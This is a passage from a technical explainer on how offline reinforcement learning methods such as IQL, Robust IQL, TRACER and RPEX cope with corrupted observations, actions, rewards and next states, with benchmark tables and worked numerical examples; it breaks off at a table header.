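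The test has no results for IQL itself. It includes IFQL, a relative of IQL with a different kind of policy, but the paper describes the results without giving exact scores. The paper's own method, DriftQL, did best on the cube task at every level. In the maze, the algorithm ReBRAC was ahead at the milder levels and DriftQL was ahead at 40%. It therefore remains untested how much better IQL copes with bad actions that were recorded correctly than with actions that were recorded falsely, although running IQL on both kinds of data for the same task would be a simple experiment.

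## Corrupted next states

IQL does not tolerate corrupted next states. With random noise in 30% of them, its average score across the three robots is 18.6, compared with 59.1 for corrupted rewards and 63.3 for noisy actions. BC, which ignores next states, averages 23.8, so IQL would do better on these datasets without its value estimates.

| Method | Random: HalfCheetah | Random: Walker2d | Random: Hopper | Adversarial: HalfCheetah | Adversarial: Walker2d | Adversarial: Hopper |
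|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 36.7 | 17.7 | 1.3 | 26.7 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| RIQL | 43.1 | 78.2 | 51.5 | 35.8 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 33.7 | 54.5 | 65.2 | 35.5 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| SQL | 35.5 | 15.3 | 24.3 | 10.4 | 2.7 | 18.9 |
| CQL | 29.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| MSG | 1.7 | 7.4 | 12.4 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| EDAC | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −1.3 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| BC | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 |

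Random noise lowers IQL's score to about BC's level on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and far below it on Hopper. These scores from Yang and colleagues have been reproduced more closely than some of their others. When *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* re-ran their code with random noise in 2025, IQL scored 37.1, 14.9 and 0.8, and RIQL scored 42.0, 80.0 and 44.6.

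### States that V has never seen

The algorithm in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* avoids evaluating unseen actions, but it can still evaluate unseen states because its Q-target, r + γV(s'), uses whatever next state is recorded in the dataset.

Noise can easily produce an impossible state. Suppose a patient's next blood pressure reading is 110 over 85, and the two numbers have standard deviations of 20 and 12 in the archive. Noise within the test's limits can change the reading to 90 over 97. Other patients may have had a systolic pressure of 90 or a diastolic pressure of 97, but no patient can have both, because diastolic pressure can't exceed systolic. V has never trained on such a state, and nothing in its training limits the value it gives.

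Observation corruption adds the same noise to the current state, but V then trains on the false state, so its estimate there is based on at least some data. This helps explain why the two kinds of corruption affect IQL so differently.

The policy still trains on true current states and actions, so false next states can harm it only through the imitation weights. At worst, as with false rewards, IQL copies the worst recorded behavior, which in the medium-replay datasets is bad enough to explain scores near zero.

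### Why the errors do not cancel

Random changes to a state do not average out the way random changes to a reward do, because noise that is symmetric around the true state usually produces values of V that aren't symmetric around the true state's value.

Suppose, ignoring rewards and discounting, that dose A leads to a stable condition worth 8, where small differences in the readings hardly matter. Dose B leads to a condition worth 10, but only within a narrow range of readings, and V gives readings outside that range a value of −10. Someone now corrupts 30% of the next states by enough to leave the range. The critic still learns 8 for A, but for B it learns

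0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

IQL then favors A, although B is better. Such errors penalize good actions that lead to delicate situations, so they can make IQL perform worse than BC. Hopping on one leg seems to be such a situation, since a small change in posture can determine whether the robot falls. HalfCheetah recordings never end early in a fall, which may be why IQL loses less there. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

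The errors also spread backward through the data, just as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes for overestimated unseen actions. Suppose V misjudges corrupted next states by an average of d, over and above its error e on ordinary states. If 30% of next states are corrupted and the error is the same everywhere, then

e = γ(e + 0.3d), so e = 0.3γd/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99, an average error of one point on false next states grows into an error of about 30 points everywhere. A uniform error would do no harm, because it would cancel in the advantage, Q − V. In practice, V is much more sensitive to noise after some actions than after others, and those differences remain in the imitation weights. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates makes this corruption more harmful, because it can drive values steadily downward.

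Extra data does not necessarily repair the damage from corrupted next states. *Robust Policy Expansion* continued training IQL online for a million steps, while still corrupting the stored data at a rate of 50%. On Walker2d, IQL's score rose from 64.7 to 106.8 with corrupted actions and from 77.2 to 90.1 with corrupted rewards, but fell from 14.9 to 4.5 with corrupted next states. The paper attributes the poor results with corrupted next states to errors in the value targets.

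### How the dataset changes the damage

IQL loses much less on the medium-expert datasets, where half of the data comes from experts. Under random next-state corruption, the scores are:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 80.4 | 100.3 | 69.7 |
| RIQL | 92.2 | 112.8 | 84.6 |
| SQL | 78.3 | 93.5 | 75.8 |
| CQL | 54.0 | 82.0 | 26.7 |
| BC | 59.9 | 97.9 | 52.4 |

This is partly because bad imitation weights matter less when most of the recorded behavior is good. On Walker2d, BC scores 97.9 without weights, and IQL scores only 2.4 points higher. But IQL scores well above BC on the other two robots, so its value estimates must still contain useful information.

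The noise may also be milder on the medium-expert data. It is scaled by the standard deviation of each dataset's own next states, which probably vary more in the mixed medium-replay data. If so, noise of scale 1 produces larger physical changes in the medium-replay data.

Ant Maze is more sensitive, so Yang and colleagues reduced the scale to 0.3 and the corruption rate to 20%. Even so, IQL lost at least half of its score on medium mazes and nearly all of it on large ones. The clean-data scores below come from separate runs listed in *Drift Q-Learning*.

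| Ant Maze task | IQL, clean data | IQL, false next states | RIQL, false next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 66 | 32.7 | 63.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 74 | 35.5 | 41.8 |
| Large, play | 42 | 1.6 | 25.0 |
| Large, diverse | 30 | 2.5 | 16.5 |

A false next state can also make an action look too good. In a maze, if the noise moves the recorded position to the other side of a wall, the critic learns that an ordinary step leads much closer to the goal. The expectile in V then gives this overestimate extra weight. In *Robust Policy Expansion*, RIQL did somewhat better on the two large mazes, scoring 33.3 and 23.3 at the same corruption settings.

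### Heavy-tailed targets

Yang and colleagues trace IQL's collapse to the distribution of its Q-targets. After training IQL for three million steps, they collected 2,048 samples and measured how common extreme values were. Corrupted rewards barely changed the distribution, while corrupted next states made it heavy-tailed.

Their measure was kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (X − mean)⁴ / [average of (X − mean)²]².

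Kurtosis raises each value's distance from the mean to the fourth power, so distant values count far more than nearby ones. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one. If 99 of 100 values are identical and one differs, it is about 98, no matter how large the difference is. On Hopper and Walker2d, corrupting next states raised the kurtosis of the targets well above its level with clean data or corrupted rewards, and scores were generally lower when kurtosis was higher.

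*Robust Policy Expansion* also finds that heavy tails in the Q-targets arise mainly when next states are corrupted. It reports excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so its value of 0.3 for a policy trained on clean data corresponds to 3.3 on Yang and colleagues' scale.

A false next state can change the target much more than a false reward can, because the target's value term, V, is much larger than its reward term. If a robot earns about 3 points per step, a false reward between −30 and 30 moves the target by at most 33 points. But V adds up discounted rewards over a long future, so it is about 300 for a robot that is running steadily. If a false next state makes that robot appear about to fall, the target could move by nearly 300 points. Errors this large occur in only a few targets, whereas false rewards affect many.

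Yang and colleagues took the samples after training, when V had already learned from corrupted targets, so some of the extreme values may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Kurtosis also doesn't measure the direction of errors. In the example of doses A and B, the harm comes from errors that lower one action's average more than the other's, which can happen without extreme values. Stronger evidence comes from changing how the critic treats large errors.

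### The Huber loss

The critic's squared error gives large errors a very large influence. Yang and colleagues replaced it with the Huber loss, which is

- x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ,
- |x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ,

where x is the target minus the critic's estimate and δ is a threshold. Below the threshold, the pull on the estimate grows with the error, as it does for squared error. Above it, the pull stays the same however large the error becomes.

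Suppose five similar records have targets of 10, 10, 10, 10 and −90. Squared error leads to the mean, which is −10. With δ = 1, the Huber estimate q lies slightly below 10, where the upward pull of four small errors balances the fixed downward pull of one large error:

4 × (10 − q) = 1, so q = 9.75.

If the false target were −9,000, the mean would fall to −1,792, but the Huber estimate would still be 9.75. If 30% of the targets are far too low and the others agree, the Huber estimate falls by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 points. Dose B in the earlier example would then have a value of about 9.57, still higher than A's.

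A small error of this kind can still build up through the recursion to as much as 0.43/(1−0.99), or 43 points. With squared error, false next states that V undervalues by 100 points would lead to a total error of nearly 3,000 points.

In Yang and colleagues' test, adding the Huber loss to IQL made it much more robust to corrupted next states. RIQL combines this loss with two other changes. Doubling the scale of the random noise lowers RIQL's score only from 78.2 to 77.8 on Walker2d and from 51.5 to 45.8 on Hopper.

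The adversarial results are less certain. RIQL scores 60.6 on Walker2d and 65.7 on Hopper, but with standard deviations of 21.8 and 21.1 over only four seeds. At the doubled scale, RIQL scores 66.0 on Walker2d but only 29.9 on Hopper, where SQL scores 24.3 and BC 19.5.

The Huber loss can be misleading when rare outcomes are real, because it treats them the same way as recording errors. If the −90 came from an accurate record of a severe reaction to the drug, the dose's true average value would be −10, and an estimate of 9.75 would hide the danger. This problem matters little for the simulated robots, because the current state and action almost entirely determine the next state, but it could matter a great deal in medicine.

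### What the theory guarantees

Yang and colleagues support the Huber loss with a mathematical result, their Lemma 5. It holds V fixed and assumes that each recorded target equals the true expected target plus noise. The noise must average zero, and the average of |noise|^(1+ν) must be finite for some ν above 0. Extreme values may therefore be common enough to make the variance infinite. The largest error in the critic's estimates then shrinks at least as fast as

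N^(−min{ν/(1+ν), 1/2}), up to a constant factor,

where N is the size of the dataset. If the variance is finite (ν = 1 or more), reducing this bound tenfold takes 100 times as much data. If ν = 0.5, it takes 1,000 times as much.

The assumption that the noise averages zero is the weak point. An adversary who chooses next states with low values produces errors that mostly lower the target. In the five-record example, the errors are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −100, which average −20. Random corruption usually violates the assumption too, as dose B showed, because V does not respond symmetrically to changes in the state.

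The lemma also describes a different benefit from the one in that example. It shows that the estimate approaches the mean of the targets, which is the right answer only if the noise averages to zero. When the noise is lopsided, the Huber estimate approaches the mean only if δ grows with the dataset. In the example, a large enough δ would give the mean, −10, which the critic should avoid. Yang and colleagues kept δ fixed during training, and the loss protected the critic because the estimate did not follow the mean.

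The proof also assumes a separate estimate for every state-action pair, whereas the robots' states almost never repeat. It covers only one round of learning, because V stays fixed. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) explains that Huber-style updates in Q-learning do not follow the gradient of any loss function, which makes it hard to work out where repeated updates will settle. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the Huber loss than the lemma is.

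### Two meanings of δ

Yang and colleagues describe δ in two incompatible ways. Applying their formula to the five targets shows what it implies:

| δ in the formula | Huber estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.975 |
| 1 | 9.75 |
| 40 | 0 |
| 80 or more | −10 |

The best estimate is close to the median when δ is small, as with absolute error, and is the mean when δ is large, as with squared error. The standard definition, used in PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.huber_loss*, differs from the paper's formula only by a factor of δ, which does not change the best estimate.

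Yet Yang and colleagues claim in an appendix that a small δ makes the loss similar to squared error and a large δ makes it similar to absolute error. The formula contradicts this, but the experiments seem to fit the appendix. RIQL scored closest to ordinary IQL, which uses squared error, at δ = 0.1. The researchers also generally found that δ = 0.1 worked best for corrupted observations and actions, where the Huber loss helped least, and that δ = 1 worked best for corrupted next states, where it helped more.

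The setting in their experiments may therefore be the inverse of the δ in the formula, for example with 1/δ as the threshold. This evidence is indirect, since a nearly absolute loss might also score poorly because it is harder to train. The instructions that Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) published with their code explain how to run the corruption tests but do not define δ.

The discrepancy makes little difference to the main next-state results. If one δ is the reciprocal of the other, the two are equal at δ = 1, the value used in five of the six tests. The sixth, HalfCheetah under random corruption, used δ = 3. Anyone adapting RIQL to new data should check which errors the program treats as large, because if they misread δ, they would weaken the protection when they meant to strengthen it.

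### Transitions and trajectories

A dataset can contain false next states without false current states only if it stores each transition separately. In an archive that stores each patient's visits as a sequence, one false reading affects two transitions, as the next state of one and the current state of the following one. If 30% of the readings in a long sequence are false and the errors are independent, 51% of the transitions (1 − 0.7²) contain at least one false state.

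Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test excludes this case. They chose separate corruption to compare the weaknesses of each element, and they argue that it can happen in practice because programs commonly load offline data into memory as separate transitions.

Shared errors might harm IQL's critic less. If the impossible reading 90 over 97 appears as both the next state and the following current state, V trains on it together with the treatment and outcome that really followed. V's estimate for that reading, and therefore the target for the earlier visit, could be roughly right. But the policy would now learn from false observations. Running IQL on sequences with shared errors would show which effect is larger, but Yang and colleagues left such dependence between states to future work.

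Decision Transformer already learns from sequences, and its scores in the opening table come from data with shared errors. It averages 51.1 under random corruption and 50.2 under adversarial corruption, far above IQL, though its test took a different form. It learns from the rewards recorded after each action rather than using V(s') as a target, so a false state cannot change the return attached to earlier actions.

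*Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that methods which learn from estimated next-state values tend to do worse than Decision Transformer on corrupted data, especially when data is scarce. The paper modifies Decision Transformer, in part by adding a step that repeatedly corrects false records instead of only limiting their influence. The conference version, *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, reports that the modified method outperformed earlier ones under various kinds of corruption.

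## Robust IQL and its three modifications

Yang and colleagues designed Robust IQL (RIQL) to withstand all four kinds of corruption. It keeps IQL's state-value network, expectile and weighted imitation, but changes the scale of the states, the loss that trains the critics, and how it combines the critics' estimates.

### Observation normalization

Before training, RIQL puts every measurement in a state on a common scale. For each measurement, it computes one mean and one variance over all N current states and all N next states together:

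μ = (1/2N) × Σ (sᵢ + s'ᵢ)

σ² = (1/2N) × Σ [(sᵢ − μ)² + (s'ᵢ − μ)²]

Robust IQL then replaces s with (s − μ)/σ and s' with (s' − μ)/σ, using the same pooled μ and σ for both. The test corrupts the two copies of a state separately, so separate statistics for s and s' could differ. Pooling prevents V, which takes both s and s' as inputs, from receiving two different numbers for the same blood pressure reading.

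Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu found in 2021 that normalization helps little in ordinary offline learning. On corrupted data, however, Yang and colleagues found that it improved IQL in most of their tests, with both the medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. They suggest that normalization keeps measurements with large values from having too much influence.

The way the test adds noise makes this plausible. Suppose a patient's state includes blood pressure, with a standard deviation of 20, and blood potassium, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Corruption at scale 1 changes blood pressure by up to 20 and potassium by up to 0.5. A new network's weights are of similar size for all inputs, so the error in blood pressure can change its output 40 times as much as the error in potassium. Training can gradually correct this imbalance when the data is clean, but with corrupted data it has to do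 so despite large errors in the dominant input. After normalization, both errors are at most about 1.

Normalization does not remove noise, since an error of half a standard deviation remains half a standard deviation. It also relies on the mean and variance, which extreme values can distort. The corruption in the main tests hardly changes either one. Random noise in 30% of the current states raises the pooled standard deviation by only about 2.5%. But if 1% of blood pressure readings were entered as 1,200 instead of 120, the standard deviation would rise from 20 to about 109, and normalization would shrink the real differences between patients to less than a fifth of their proper size.

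### Why the twin minimum can run away

Standard IQL uses the smaller of two critics' estimates, called the twin minimum. This protects against most kinds of corruption but is harmful when next states are corrupted. Yang and colleagues tracked the critics' average estimates on Hopper and found that the twin minimum kept pushing them down until they became hugely negative.

The recursion between Q and V explains how a small penalty can become so large. Suppose the two critics' estimates vary around the correct value with a standard deviation of σ. By the approximation given below, the smaller one is too low by about 0.59σ on average. V learns the lowered value and passes it into the next Q-targets, where the minimum lowers it again. If σ stays fixed and is the same everywhere, the error in the critics settles at

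0.99 × 0.59σ / (1 − 0.99), or about 58σ.

There may be no such limit if the critics disagree more as their estimates grow. Suppose a value has already turned negative and σ is always a fraction k of its size. Ignoring rewards, each round multiplies the value by 0.99 × (1 + 0.59k). If k is above about 1.7%, this factor exceeds 1 and the value falls without end. Next-state corruption produces heavy-tailed targets, which could easily cause that much disagreement.

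### A quantile of several critics

RIQL trains K critics and uses Q_α, a low quantile of their estimates, instead of the minimum. It sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 1 + α(K − 1), where α lies between 0 and 1. If that position is not a whole number, RIQL interpolates between the two adjacent estimates.

Suppose five critics estimate the value of a dose as 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9. With α = 0.25, the position is 2, so Q_α is the second-lowest estimate, 6. With α = 0.5, Q_α is the median, 7. With α = 0.1, the position is 1.4, so Q_α is four-tenths of the way from 2 to 6, which is 3.6. The twin minimum is the special case where K = 2 and α = 0.

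Q_α replaces the critic's estimate in the loss for V, where the error u becomes Q_α(s,a) − V(s), and in the imitation weight, which becomes exp(β × [Q_α(s,a) − V(s)]). Disagreement among the critics about a record therefore lowers both its contribution to V and its influence on the policy. If the critics disagree equally about every action in a state, Q_α and V fall by the same amount and the weights don't change, so the policy is affected only when the critics disagree more about some records than others.

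### How large the penalty is

Yang and colleagues give a standard approximation for the size of the penalty. If the critics' estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then Q_α is on average about m − zσ, where

z = Φ⁻¹([(1 − α)(K − 1) + 0.625] / [K + 0.25]).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. For the twin minimum, p = 1.625/2.25, or 0.722, which gives z = 0.59.

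The formula holds only when α selects a single critic. With K = 5 and α = 0.1, it gives 0.86, but RIQL interpolates between the lowest critic (z = 1.18) and the second lowest (z = 0.50), which gives 0.6 × 1.18 + 0.4 × 0.50, or about 0.91.

The last column below shows how the penalty affects imitation by comparing two records of equally good doses in the same state, with β = 3. The critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the disputed record and 0.2 for the other.

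| Critics (K) | α | Penalty, in standard deviations | Weight of the disputed record relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (standard IQL) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Using more critics does not necessarily make the estimates more pessimistic. With α = 0.25, five critics penalize disagreement slightly less than standard IQL, which takes the minimum of two critics. Yang and colleagues used a harsher penalty than standard IQL in nine of their 24 main tests and a milder one in the other fifteen. For next-state corruption on Hopper, they used the median, which applies no penalty.

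The benefit in those fifteen tests may come from stability instead. If one critic's estimate drifts far too low, it becomes the minimum of two, whereas the second-lowest of five is then the lowest estimate from the other four critics.

### Penalizing recorded data instead of unseen actions

RIQL's penalty lowers the values of recorded actions, whereas EDAC and MSG use disagreement between critics to lower the values of unseen ones. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between the critics' mean estimate and Q_α was larger in the corrupted part of a dataset than in the clean part, and that it grew when they added critics or lowered α. RIQL can therefore reduce the influence of many corrupted records without labels identifying them.

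The penalty, however, depends on how much the critics disagree, not on whether a record is false. All the critics train on the same records and share one V, so they can still agree when the records contain a consistent error. If a clerk always recorded a dose of 4 as 7 for one group of patients, every critic would learn the same wrong value. The penalty can also fall on true records. Critics are likely to disagree about patients with a rare condition because there are few similar records to learn from, and RIQL would then give less weight to the little evidence there is about how to treat them.

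### The complete algorithm

After normalizing the states, RIQL repeats four steps three million times:

1. It draws a batch of 256 transitions.
2. It moves V(s) toward the 0.7-expectile of Q_α(s,a).
3. It trains each critic separately to predict r + γV(s'), using the Huber loss to limit the pull of extreme targets.
4. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighted by exp(3 × [Q_α(s,a) − V(s)]).

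When the policy runs, the states it receives must be normalized with the same μ and σ.

### Results

RIQL's average score was higher than IQL's in every group of tests that Yang and colleagues ran:

| Test | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay, random | 43.6 | 60.0 |
| Medium-replay, adversarial | 33.1 | 56.2 |
| Medium-replay, random, doubled scale (two robots) | 46.6 | 71.6 |
| Medium-replay, adversarial, doubled scale (two robots) | 20.8 | 46.6 |
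| Medium-expert, random | 81.5 | 95.3 |
| Ant Maze, random | 19.4 | 34.5 |

RIQL's average advantage is largest under next-state corruption, where IQL was weakest. This type of corruption accounts for about 59% of the total gain in the main random test and 48% in the adversarial one.

Some of RIQL's lead over IQL may have little to do with corruption, because RIQL seems to score about 9 points higher on clean data. Yang and colleagues report that RIQL lost 17.0% of its clean-data score under random corruption and 22.0% under adversarial corruption. The rough calculation used earlier for the other methods then gives RIQL a clean-data average of about 72, compared with about 63 for IQL. The gap widens to 16 points under random corruption and 23 under adversarial corruption.

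*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* re-ran the comparison in 2025, and RIQL again outscored IQL on average. RIQL averaged 58.4 and IQL 44.5, a lead of 13.9 points, compared with 16.4 in the original experiments.

The extra critics add little training time. In Yang and colleagues' measurements on Hopper, 1,000 updates took 9.2 seconds for RIQL, 8.7 for IQL, 14.1 for EDAC and 28.9 for Decision Transformer. At that rate, a full run of three million updates takes RIQL about 7.7 hours, 25 minutes more than IQL. *Robust Policy Expansion* reports a larger difference on different hardware, with 22.7 seconds for RIQL and 17.4 for IQL.

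### What each change contributes

Yang and colleagues removed the three changes one at a time and tested the reduced versions on Walker2d and Hopper. They corrupted each of the four elements at a rate of 20%, so about 59% of transitions contained at least one error. Every removal lowered the average score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. They attribute this larger drop to how well the Huber loss handles corrupted next states.

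They then repeated the test with one kind of corruption at a time. In the version without the quantile, they restored the twin minimum.

| Change | Observations | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Huber loss | Helps less | Helps less | Helps more | Helps more |
| Quantile of critics | Helps more | Helps more | Helps less | Helps less |

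The Huber loss and the quantile complement each other, probably because the quantile can help with corruption that the Huber loss misses. A false reward or next state can move the Q-target far from the targets of similar records, and the Huber loss limits that target's influence. A false observation or action leaves the target correct, so the Huber loss may have nothing to limit, but disagreement between critics can still reveal that the record does not fit with similar ones.

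### The problem of choosing the settings

RIQL has three settings that IQL lacks, and Yang and colleagues chose them separately for each pairing of robot and corruption. They searched over 24 combinations: two values of K, three of α and four of δ, the threshold in the Huber loss. The twelve main random tests use nine different combinations. IQL used the same β and τ throughout.

This makes the comparison less fair and is hard to imitate in practice. A hospital with a corrupted archive usually would not know whether the doses, the readings or the outcomes were wrong. It also could not compare 24 policies in a clean simulator, and offline learning is meant to avoid trying them on patients.

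Part of the advantage from such a search can be luck. RIQL's scores in the main random test have an average standard deviation of about 4 points across seeds, so an average over four seeds has a standard error of about 2. If all 24 combinations were equally good, the best of 24 such averages would exceed the true score by about 1.95 standard errors, or 4 points. This upper estimate, which applies only if the published scores come from the same runs as the search, is much smaller than RIQL's lead of 16.4 points. RIQL also kept most of its lead with new seeds in the *Robust Policy Expansion* re-run, which suggests that luck played a limited part. But the re-run used settings that Yang and colleagues had already chosen, so it doesn't show how RIQL performs without tuning.

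Yang and colleagues offer some guidance for unknown corruption. When they corrupted all four elements of the Walker2d and Hopper data at a rate of 20%, K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1 gave the best or nearly the best results. They advise raising α to about 0.25 if only the next states are corrupted, to avoid excessive pessimism. A user could start from the first set of values, but they come from tests on only two simulated robots, and the right δ also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubled, typical errors in the Q-target would double, and more of them would exceed the threshold of δ = 1 and be treated as extreme.

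### TRACER

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, built a more elaborate algorithm on RIQL and presented it at NeurIPS 2024. (The first authors of the two papers are both called Rui Yang but are different people.) Their algorithm, TRACER, keeps RIQL's ensemble, its Huber loss and its weighted imitation. It makes three additions:

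- Each critic predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of a single number. TRACER represents the distribution by 32 sampled points.
- Three further networks predict the state, the action and the reward in a record, each from the other two and the predicted returns. TRACER then trains the critics so that replacing a recorded element with its prediction changes the distribution of returns as little as possible.
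- TRACER measures how spread out each distribution is, using a quantity called entropy. It divides the record's weight in this additional training by the exponential of the entropy, so one more unit of entropy cuts the weight by a factor of about 2.7.

The second addition uses the connections between the elements of a record. Suppose someone has changed a dose from 4 to 7, but the patient's readings and outcome are typical of a dose of 4. A network that predicts the dose from the rest of the record might give a number close to 4, and the critics would then learn from both that prediction and the false entry. The approach is Bayesian in that it treats the distribution of returns as unknown and all the recorded elements as evidence about it.

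The third addition assumes that corrupted records have higher entropy. To check this, Yang, Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew 500 batches, each with 32 corrupted and 32 clean records, and counted the batches in which the corrupted records had the higher average entropy. The count fluctuated but tended to rise during training. This shows a difference between groups, which is much easier to detect than a single corrupted record. If the average entropy of corrupted records were higher by half a standard deviation, the corrupted group would have the higher average in about 98% of batches, but a single corrupted record would have higher entropy than a single clean one only about 64% of the time.

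TRACER's scores compare with those of IQL and RIQL as follows:

| Corrupted elements | IQL | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, random | 43.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| One at a time, adversarial | 33.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| All four, random and adversarial combined | 18.3 | 20.3 | 24.5 |

When one element is corrupted, TRACER is slightly better than RIQL. It scores higher in 16 of the 24 tests, ties in two and scores lower in six. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds.

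When all four elements are corrupted, protecting against each kind of error separately does not protect against all of them together. Each element has a corruption rate of 30%, so about 76% of transitions contain at least one error. RIQL's lead over IQL shrinks to two points, and IQL scores higher on Hopper under random corruption and on Walker2d under adversarial corruption. BC averages 16.0, so even TRACER gains only 8.5 points from using rewards and next states.

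TRACER's advantage is much larger on medium-expert data with all four elements randomly corrupted. It scores 47.0 on Walker2d and 55.5 on Hopper, while RIQL scores 23.6 and 3.9. On two medium-sized Ant Maze tasks, TRACER scores 7.5 and 6.6, while RIQL and IQL both score zero. TRACER's designers ran these comparisons themselves and do not list the settings they used for RIQL.

TRACER takes 19.4 seconds per 1,000 updates, compared with 9.2 for RIQL. It also uses different settings for different kinds of corruption, though fewer than RIQL does. Nine of its twelve tests with random corruption of one element use the same combination of settings.

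Yang, Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far corruption can shift TRACER's values. Like the bound for IQL, it guarantees nothing at the corruption levels in the experiments.

### Fine-tuning a RIQL policy online

A policy trained offline is often trained further online. *Robust Policy Expansion*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, argues that this exposes a weakness in RIQL, because the heavy tails of its policies matter more once the agent explores.

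The paper attributes the heavy tails to weighted imitation, which passes extreme values from the critics into the policy. This does not explain why RIQL, which reduces the effect of extreme targets, has the heavier-tailed policy. One possible reason is that kurtosis, the measure used, also rises when the ordinary values move closer together. RIQL may concentrate its policy more tightly around good actions, which would make the same few stray actions count as more extreme. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

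When both algorithms continued training on partly corrupted new data, IQL's average rose from 44.5 to 50.3 and RIQL's fell from 58.4 to 54.9, so RIQL lost most of its lead.

RIQL's average fell because of a minority of the tests. It improved in eight of the twelve but lost 37 points with corrupted actions on Walker2d and 49 with corrupted observations on Hopper. IQL, despite its lighter tails, lost 40 points in the same Hopper test, so heavy tails are unlikely to be the only cause.

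The proposed remedy, RPEX (robust policy expansion), builds on policy expansion (PEX), a 2023 method by Haichao Zhang, Weiwen Xu and Haonan Yu. PEX keeps the offline policy fixed and trains a second policy beside it. At each step, both policies propose an action, and PEX chooses between them at random, favoring the one with the higher Q-value. RPEX adds a correction to this choice:

κ × [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / π(a|s), with κ = 0.1.

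The correction is negative for an action that is worse than the state's estimated value, and dividing by the action's probability makes it much larger in magnitude for rare actions. For example, if two actions both have an advantage of −1, the correction is −0.2 for one with a probability of 0.5 and −10 for one with a probability of 0.01. RPEX therefore mainly suppresses actions that look bad and that the policy seldom takes, which are typical of a heavy tail. It limits the fraction to between −10,000 and 100, and the upper limit keeps rare actions with falsely high values from gaining too much.

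The paper gives two inconsistent forms of the selection rule. Its derivation puts the correction inside an exponential, which always produces valid probabilities. The final formula adds it outside the exponential, where a large negative correction can make a probability negative. Anyone implementing RPEX from the formula alone would have to resolve this.

The average scores after fine-tuning were:

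| Method of fine-tuning | Starting from IQL | Starting from RIQL |
|---|---|---|
| None (offline score) | 44.5 | 58.4 |
| Continued training | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| PEX | 53.5 | 66.6 |
| RPEX | 59.1 | 75.2 |

The paper reports that RPEX improves on PEX by about 13.6%, and the averages for RIQL in the table give about 13%. PEX alone turns RIQL's loss into a gain of 8 points, and the correction adds almost 9 more. Much of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the offline policy fixed and training a second one.

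RPEX helps least when next states are corrupted, because a better choice of actions cannot correct the resulting errors in the Q-targets. Starting from RIQL, it beats PEX by about 3 points on Walker2d and 4 on Hopper, and matches it on HalfCheetah.

RPEX also depends on knowing which element of the data is corrupted. In the main results, it makes four times as many updates when actions are corrupted, and it uses a different method of extracting the policy when observations are corrupted. Neither choice works as well under the other kinds of corruption. A user who could not identify the corrupted element would have to choose one configuration for all of them, and the main results do not show how well that would work.

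## Corrupted observations, where robust variants still fail

The changes in Robust IQL (RIQL) help least when the recorded current states are wrong. With random noise in 30% of these observations, RIQL averages 39.4 across the three robots, compared with 33.5 for IQL. RIQL averages 57.6 with the same noise in next states, 70.5 with corrupted rewards and 72.7 with corrupted actions. Yang and colleagues also found that observation noise was the hardest kind of corruption for RIQL when they varied the corruption rate on Walker2d from 0 to 50%.

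| Method | Random: HalfCheetah | Random: Walker2d | Random: Hopper | Adversarial: HalfCheetah | Adversarial: Walker2d | Adversarial: Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 21.4 | 27.2 | 52.0 | 32.6 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
| RIQL | 27.3 | 28.4 | 62.4 | 35.7 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 33.7 | 54.5 | 65.2 | 35.5 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| CQL | 9.0 | 19.4 | 42.8 | 5.0 | 61.8 | 78.0 |
| BC | 33.4 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
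| SQL | 4.1 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| EDAC | 2.1 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 36.2 |
| MSG | −0.2 | −0.4 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 16.0 |

Under random noise, BC beats both IQL and RIQL on HalfCheetah, so the value estimates make the policy worse there. Under adversarial changes, CQL beats RIQL on Hopper by 27 points. Decision Transformer has the highest score in all three random-noise columns. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its use of past states, since a policy that uses several readings depends less on any single one. They suggest giving RIQL past states too.

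### Errors in the input of every network

Each kind of corruption enters IQL's training at different points:

| Corrupted element | Critic | State value V | Policy |
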